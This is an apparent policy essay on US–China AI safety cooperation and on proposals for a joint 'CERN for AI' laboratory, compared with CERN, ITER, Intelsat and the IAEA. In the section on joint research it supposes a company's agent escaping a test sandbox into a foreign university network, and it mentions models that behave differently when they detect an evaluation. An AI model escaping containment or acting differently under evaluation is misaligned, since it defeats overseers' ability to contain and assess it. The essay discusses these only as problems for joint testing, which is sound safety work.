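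Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Agreed terms would help only partly. The glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue shows that experts can translate the vocabulary, but officials would still have to decide which of the events it describes require notifying the other country.

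Some Americans doubt that the governments can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require.

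Lewis's objection leaves room for Liu's proposal. Lewis thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic subjects for talks, and shared terms would fit among them. McGuire's objection is harder to answer, since better definitions won't make either country want to win less. But McGuire also thinks talks could help the governments understand the risks, and neither country would lose its place in the race by promising to report accidents.

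### From warnings to joint research

An incident channel is a form of coordination in which each government deals with its own companies and tells the other what happened. It does not require American and Chinese researchers to work together.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model, and enters a Chinese university's network. Through the channel, an American official would tell a Chinese official that the escape was an accident and that the company had stopped the agent. For the incident to lead to joint research, technical staff from both countries would then have to meet and agree on a question, such as which sandbox designs would have held the agent. The two teams could build the same sandboxes, test them with an open model that both can download, and compare the results. Neither team would need the American company's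 model or logs.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested technical exchanges on this problem. He would also include tests for loss of control and for models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. He doesn't think the governments would need to accept binding limits on their own AI first.

They would need several things that the channel doesn't provide. Each government would have to name an institute and let its staff talk directly to the other side. The institutes would need funding for work that continues between incidents, and a rule about what they may publish. Grant conditions could keep American universities from taking part if the Chinese partner was on a restricted party list, so CAISI may be a more practical partner, if it is willing.

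Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release could be the first step, because it would bring evaluators into the talks. China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention the plan.

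## Proposals for a joint AI safety laboratory, and the record of CERN and ITER

American and Chinese evaluators can exchange best practices without a joint laboratory, but researchers who wanted to work together every day would need a site, a budget and rules about who owns the results. Most proposals for a joint AI laboratory are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some also draw on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France.

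### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the following year. American laboratories then had the best accelerators, and European physicists were leaving to use them. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes CERN as a way to pool money and expertise for research that no single country could afford. This is still true of its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of building it at about $4.75 billion.

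CERN's members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to their national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total and Bulgaria less than 1%, but each has one vote on the governing Council. A simple majority settles most questions. Some decisions about money need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs everyone's consent. No country can therefore control the Council or block the budget by itself, however much it pays.

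The convention also forbids work for "military requirements" and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Under these rules CERN has few secrets to protect, so it can more easily admit researchers from many countries, and its members have little reason to quarrel over who owns a discovery. One of its researchers proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists share information, and in 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software.

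CERN's members still argue over money and jobs. In the 1960s they couldn't agree which country should host the next big accelerator, and Britain pulled out of the project for a time. In 1971 they agreed to build it next to the existing laboratory. The Large Hadron Collider started about three years late, in 2008, and broke down nine days later. But CERN had used its members' cash to buy most of the machine directly, so one management could find the fault and repair it.

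### How ITER works

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. Europe, as host, bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each.

ITER's members contribute mostly components rather than money. Each member's agency orders components from its own industry and ships them to France. Every member wanted its companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the members divided the work on even single components. For example, European and Japanese firms made the large coils around the reactor, and the steel vessel inside them comes in nine sections from Europe and South Korea.

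ITER's central organisation has to fit the parts together, but it doesn't pay most of the manufacturers. For years it had little power over the agencies that do, so a design change could start an argument about who would pay for it. In the mid-2010s the members gave the director-general more authority and a reserve fund for such changes. Even so, some sections of the vessel arrived with misshapen edges that welders couldn't join as planned, and engineers found cracks in cooling pipes.

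The members originally expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. Under the plan that ITER presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor won't run on its intended fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, until 2039. That plan added about €5 billion to the cost, roughly the estimate for the whole project in 2006. Common estimates of the total now exceed €20 billion, but nobody can give an exact figure because each member pays its own suppliers in its own currency.

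Divided construction explains only part of this. Nobody had built such a reactor before, and the pandemic closed factories. But dividing the work did mean that governments had to negotiate over ordinary engineering mistakes.

The same arrangement may also have kept members from leaving. The United States, China and Russia have stayed in ITER through years of worsening relations, and Russia delivered one of the reactor's ring-shaped magnets in early 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. CERN, by contrast, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024. Russia wasn't a member of CERN, and CERN could run its accelerators without Russian help, whereas ITER would have struggled to replace a magnet that nobody else was making.

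Allies who want quick results should therefore follow CERN's model and give cash to a single management. For rivals, contributing parts instead has more appeal, because it makes leaving harder for every member. This would work less well for AI. Members could contribute data centres, test questions and software, but they would face ITER's problem of parts that don't fit together. In the Network's 2025 exercise, for example, an agent failed if a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. A member could also copy the software and test questions before leaving, so only the data centres would bind the partners as ITER's magnets do.

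### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the American scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted a well-funded international laboratory that would do ambitious basic research and share the results with the world. People have since used the phrase for projects that have little in common.

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. A comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that the catalogue found four meanings. (The commenter says that the AI model Claude helped to write the comment.) The four are:

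- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way for Europe to secure enough computing power to compete
- a joint project to build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones

Some projects fit none of these neatly. A centre that did only safety research, for instance, might neither test commercial models nor build its own. The International Computing and AI Network, which calls itself a "CERN for AI", has no central laboratory and pools computing power, data and researchers from several countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers also proposed a distributed institute, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. Both could help a professor who can't afford computing time, but they wouldn't give a government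 any control over what companies build.

The plans to train frontier models jointly disagree about who should belong:

| Proposal | Who would build the models |
|---|---|
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) | One exclusive, highly secured international facility |
| Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* | The United States and China, by jointly backing the world's best laboratory |
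| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) | A partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than the two leaders |
| Public AI (2025) | An "Airbus for AI", which middle powers would set up with private companies |
| Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) | A project led by the United States, with benefits for non-members |

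People can support a "CERN for AI" either to end the race between the United States and China or to help Europe join it. It makes sense to ask which kind of project is being proposed before asking whether governments should fund it.

### Four designs compared

Four of the more detailed plans for a joint institution come from different periods and address different concerns. Before the release of ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute where democracies could do research together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlines an AI Safety Project. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), written by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, sets out a plan for a European institution. *A Joint International AI Lab* (2025), written by Cass-Beggs,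 da Mota and Reddy for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, uses high-containment biology laboratories as a precedent.

| | Stanford, 2022 | AI Safety Project, 2023 | CFG, 2025 | CIGI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic and applied AI research, and research on governance | Safety research on a large scale | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and uses for it | A joint response to the risks of highly advanced AI |
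| Members | The United States and "like-minded" allies | A restricted group | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; others later with fewer rights | Countries ready for very close coordination |
| Legal form | An agreement between NSF and an American university | Similar to CERN or ITER | A Joint Undertaking under EU law | Not known |
| Budget and computing | Washington pays to start it, members share later costs; rented computing first, then its own | No figure known | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly for data centres | Not known |
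| Security | Rules in a founding agreement | Limits on membership; protection of information | Two tiers, with sensitive work in-house | Protection of model parameters; plans for emergencies |
| Publication | Academic papers | Sharing among leading countries | Open unless there is a security reason | Not known |
| Ownership of results | The founding agreement decides | No rule known | The institution licenses its models; companies that pay can get partial rights | Not known |

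Despite its title, the CFG blueprint departs from nearly every rule that made CERN work. CERN was founded by treaty, while a Joint Undertaking is a public-private body that the EU sets up under its own law. Companies would help fund the new institution and could earn money from its research. Votes would depend partly on how much each country invested, and the European Commission might get a tie-breaking seat. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credits CERN's success partly to its treaty, its purely public funding and the pairing of a scientist with a political delegate from each country, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, whereas the CFG board would have only political representatives.

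There are good reasons for some of these changes. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is already political, so it is better to let governments argue openly on the board than to pretend the institution is neutral and invite hidden influence. They would keep those governments out of daily decisions. Programme directors would defend a risky idea before experts during a three-month trial period, then get five to seven years and a lot of freedom to pursue it. This method comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that only about one programme in ten might succeed.

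The blueprint's proposed budget is at least €10 billion a year, while CERN's members together pay it a little over €1 billion a year. About €25 billion of the first three-year budget would go on data centres. The EU lets each of its AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics computing time, spend up to €400 million on computing. That buys about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so €25 billion would buy roughly 310,000 at the same price. The chips last about four years on average, so the members would have to start paying for new ones soon after the first budget ran out.

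The share that would go to safety is less clear. The blueprint reserves at least 25% of spending on computing and staff for basic research, such as interpretability and systems with provable guarantees about their behaviour. A quarter of €30 billion would be €7.5 billion, more than 200 times the Alignment Project's £27 million. The rest could go to building large models, applying them and designing hardware. Under the blueprint, the institution should also eventually be able to advance the capabilities of the world's best AI systems. A government that joined to reduce AI risks would therefore be joining a new AI developer, with the capability spillovers that involves.

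The Stanford institute would probably be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues compare it with NSF's existing AI institutes, each of which gets up to $4 million a year for five years. That would pay for visiting fellows, workshops and a good research group, but not for training a frontier model.

### Who decides about a dangerous finding

A researcher at the joint laboratory might discover a cheap way to remove the safeguards from almost any downloadable model. Other scientists would need to know the method to look for a defence, but criminals would also want to know it.

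At the Stanford institute, she would work on an American campus with colleagues from several allied countries, some of them remote. They would probably be the first to hear about her method, informally. NSF would review the institute every year, but that wouldn't give it a say over each paper. The founding agreement is supposed to contain rules on research security and data sharing, so her freedom to publish would depend on what the members wrote there. If they left publication to the researchers, she could post the method online that evening.

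If governments had a veto over publication, the laboratory's results might no longer count as fundamental research under American export rules. The laboratory is meant to let researchers from different countries talk freely, but it would then have to check those rules before an American described a method to a visiting Canadian or Japanese colleague.

The CFG institution has more ways to keep research secret. When a programme begins, the leadership assigns it to a lower or upper security tier. Lower-tier research can take place in universities across Europe, while upper-tier research almost always stays with an in-house team, and only full members get access to the most sensitive models. If the researcher's programme started in the lower tier, the leadership could presumably move it to the upper one later, but her partners at other European universities might already have the code.

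Publication could involve several bodies. The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts, advises on spreading the institution's technology. Representatives of the member countries approve important decisions, and major ones need a weighted supermajority. If every country the blueprint names as a founder joined, 33 governments could learn about the method before the public did, and some of them employ hackers who would find it useful.

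It is also unclear whether this decision would reach the governments. Under the blueprint, the institution would publish the weights of fairly harmless models, license more dangerous ones to selected firms, and run the most dangerous ones itself. None of these three options covers a twelve-page paper that weakens other people's models. The descriptions of the boards don't give anyone the job of warning outside developers either.

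A working laboratory would need a named official who could delay a paper for a few weeks, warn the affected developers and tell the board afterwards. Cass-Beggs and colleagues at least treat contingency measures as a central part of the design. Their precedent, laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, is only partly useful, because a laboratory can keep the Ebola virus behind airlocks but can't stop researchers from leaving with the knowledge of how to remove a model's safeguards.

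### The best models belong to companies

Ho and colleagues list two main difficulties for an AI Safety Project: it would need access to models, and it would draw researchers away from developers. CERN never had the access problem, because no company owned a better accelerator. In AI, companies already have better equipment than a joint laboratory could afford.

One answer is for the laboratory to build its own models. Petropoulos and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company which they call relatively poorly resourced, as proof that the richest developer doesn't always win. But the Centre for Future Generations itself wrote in a later submission to the EU that DeepSeek had needed computing infrastructure worth billions of dollars, comparable to that of Western laboratories. The blueprint also reports that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in a single year, more than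 twice what the European institution would spend in three years. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind.

Supporters of a bridge-power project reply that these countries have the talent. According to the Paris Peace Forum, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes a French researcher who has spent ten years at Google in California, whom the project would still have to persuade to move.

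A safety laboratory could avoid the race by studying other people's models. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to private models, and secure enclaves might make companies less afraid of sharing them. The laboratory could also study models that anyone can download, as a lot of interpretability research does. Its findings might not apply to the newest models, so it would still want some access to those too. An access agreement with three or four companies would cost far less than 310,000 chips, though a company could cancel it after an embarrassing result.

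### A target for spies

A laboratory that trained the best models would be a target for every serious intelligence service. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the leading cyber-espionage organisations each employ more than 1,000 people, and their hackers might attack the network while others recruited an employee or tampered with hardware on its way to the building. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, says that a central American project would need the highest of the study's security levels, which is designed to withstand such attackers.

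International membership would make a joint laboratory harder to secure, because each member brings its own staff and suppliers. In an institution with 33 members, carelessness by any one government with access to the upper tier could compromise security for all of them.

Brundage argues for putting all frontier development into one project, partly because it could be highly secure. If several companies are going to train dangerous models anyway, guarding one site well may be easier than guarding five. This only works if the companies close their own projects, because otherwise the joint laboratory is one more target for spies.

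MAGIC would occupy a physically isolated building with biometric locks and patrols, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The proposal cites security clearances for classified work at CERN as a precedent, which is odd because CERN's convention requires it to make its results generally available. The proposal also acknowledges that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, since separate groups trying different approaches would probably progress faster. Its alternative is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to guard.

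A smaller safety laboratory could reduce the problem by holding little worth stealing. If it worked with downloadable models and published most of its results, it could operate more like CERN. It would have to leave some subjects, such as biological weapons, to institutions with tighter security.

### Taking researchers away from developers

Few people know how to do AI safety research, and many of them work for the companies whose models are most dangerous. If the laboratory hired 50 of them, the companies might have fewer people to check their next models before release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a joint project could make leading developers less inclined to do their own safety research, which they could treat as the laboratory's job.

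It suggests dual appointments, in which a researcher keeps her job at a company and also works for the laboratory, or advisory posts for company staff. A similar arrangement works on a large scale at CERN, which employs fewer than 3,000 people. More than 10,000 visiting researchers use its machines while remaining employees of universities and other institutes.

Physicists don't usually work for competing firms, though. At the joint laboratory, an Anthropic engineer might work alongside someone from OpenAI, and each employer would worry about what the two discussed. Dual appointments would be easiest in subjects where developers gain by sharing, such as incident reporting or methods for grading tests, and hardest for research on the companies' newest models, where the laboratory would need company staff most.

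Pay matters as well. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, could recruit only 21 additional staff in one round, leaving it with 36. It blamed its small administrative team and a shortage of specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues want their institution to avoid EuroHPC's self-imposed hiring restrictions and offer competitive salaries, though taxpayers might object to some of them.

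### How long a treaty would take

CERN took a little over four years from the first UNESCO resolution in 1950 to the convention's entry into force. ITER took 21 years from the meeting where Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a joint fusion project to the signing of the agreement. AI could change substantially even in the time it took to set up CERN, since ChatGPT came out less than four years ago.

Governments have found faster methods. CERN's founders set up a provisional organisation in 1952 and began planning while parliaments were still considering the convention. EuroHPC, an EU Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking partly for this speed, and also for its flexible governance and its ability to take money from many sources. A non-EU country can join such a body if it takes part in an EU research programme,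 as Britain did. The United States and China couldn't easily use that route, so it suits a European laboratory better than one shared by rivals.

Forethought proposes another model, Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and a group of other countries started it in August 1964 under interim agreements, and its first satellite was in orbit by the following April. The permanent treaty came into force in 1973. An American company managed the system in its early years and had the largest share of the votes, which helps to explain the speed. Members accepted American control because they wanted the satellites. Forethought expects an "Intelsat for AGI" to be unusually feasible for the same sort of reason and thinks it would carry much less risk of catastrophe than a purely American project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI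 that matches people across most kinds of work.)

China would have little reason to join on those terms. A joint project seems to need one dominant member or an existing legal system to move quickly, and a laboratory shared by the United States and China would have neither.

### A laboratory or an inspection agency

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should put their effort into an inspection agency instead. Its premise is that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. It proposes that governments first agree on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do and no developer may build, and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance. It argues that neither a new European laboratory nor a research centre without powers would stop an American company from taking a risk. According to the essay,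 a CERN for AI would help much only if it merged the leading companies during a pause in development, which the essay describes as unrealistic.

As evidence for the premise, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The idea also has powerful supporters. According to the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called at the summit in India for something like the IAEA, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Such statements commit the chief executives to little, because no one has yet specified what the inspectors could forbid.

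Frazier argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that governments should invest in research on AI risks before they regulate. He criticises a 2024 US Senate plan for favouring innovation over such research.

An argument for his side dates from 1946, when a committee advising the US government considered whether inspectors could prevent countries from secretly building bombs. It concluded that inspection alone would fail, because good scientists would find policing other people's work too dull to want to do it, and the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting. The committee proposed an international authority that would do its own research and run the most dangerous plants itself. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the Americans took to the United Nations, and states later settled for the more modest IAEA. Even the IAEA, the standard example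 of an inspection agency, depends on joint research. Scientists at its own laboratories near Vienna analyse the samples that inspectors bring back, and member governments develop many of its instruments.

The IAEA can count uranium and plutonium, but AI inspectors would have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Ho and colleagues add that states might refuse inspections for fear of losing secrets, and that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

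*A CERN for AI is a distraction* replies that political agreement should come first and technical detail later, as with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The history of limits on nuclear testing suggests caution about that order. The superpowers agreed on the 150-kiloton limit before they could measure each other's tests properly, and years of accusations followed. The negotiators of the complete test ban, however, could start from a monitoring network that already worked.

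Some designs include both an oversight agency and a joint laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes an agency that would let a country collect large numbers of chips only if it made verifiable commitments to safe practices. A single international facility would train all frontier models and share them under the agency's supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would pair an inspection agency with an American-led partnership of allies and companies. In the first design, whoever ran the agency and the facility would control both the chips and the best models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists centralisation of power as one of the main dangers of badly designed rules on computing.

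A laboratory could also reward countries for accepting inspections. Ho and colleagues suggest offering a joint project's technology to countries that agree to stricter regulation. The technology would have to be good enough to persuade them, so the laboratory would again face the problem of catching up with the companies.

A much smaller laboratory that worked only on verification would avoid most of this. It could develop devices that measure how much computing a data centre has used, or ways to prove which model gave an answer. Bucknall and colleagues rated this kind of research among the safer ones for rivals to share. The laboratory wouldn't need frontier models and could publish most of its work. Inspectors would have tools to start with if governments later agreed on red lines, and if no agreement came, the members would have lost a few million dollars a year instead of €30 billion.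 But the laboratory couldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system in the meantime, so it is no substitute for enforcement if the danger is as close as the essay warns.

### What governments have paid for

As of late November 2026, no government appears to have funded a joint laboratory of the kind these plans describe. The closest candidates are European. In July 2024 Euractiv reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion proposal for a CERN for AI. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot with about €107 million to support AI research and the use of AI in science.

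The Centre for Future Generations sees RAISE as a possible core for the larger institution, but warns that Europe spreads its researchers and computers too thinly. CAIRNE says none of the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN. In December 2025 it was still asking for a treaty-based centre under public control, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*.

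Europe has committed much more money to computers than to joint research. The Paris Peace Forum values the AI Factories and the planned, much larger "Gigafactories" at over €20 billion, though private investors are supposed to provide much of the money for the Gigafactories. Safety researchers can apply for time on some of these machines, as can start-ups developing commercial chatbots.

The bridge-power partnership, the Airbus for AI and the joint US–China laboratory are still proposals. Governments have instead funded safety research through the Network's tests and through grants such as the Alignment Project's, which let researchers stay in their own institutions.
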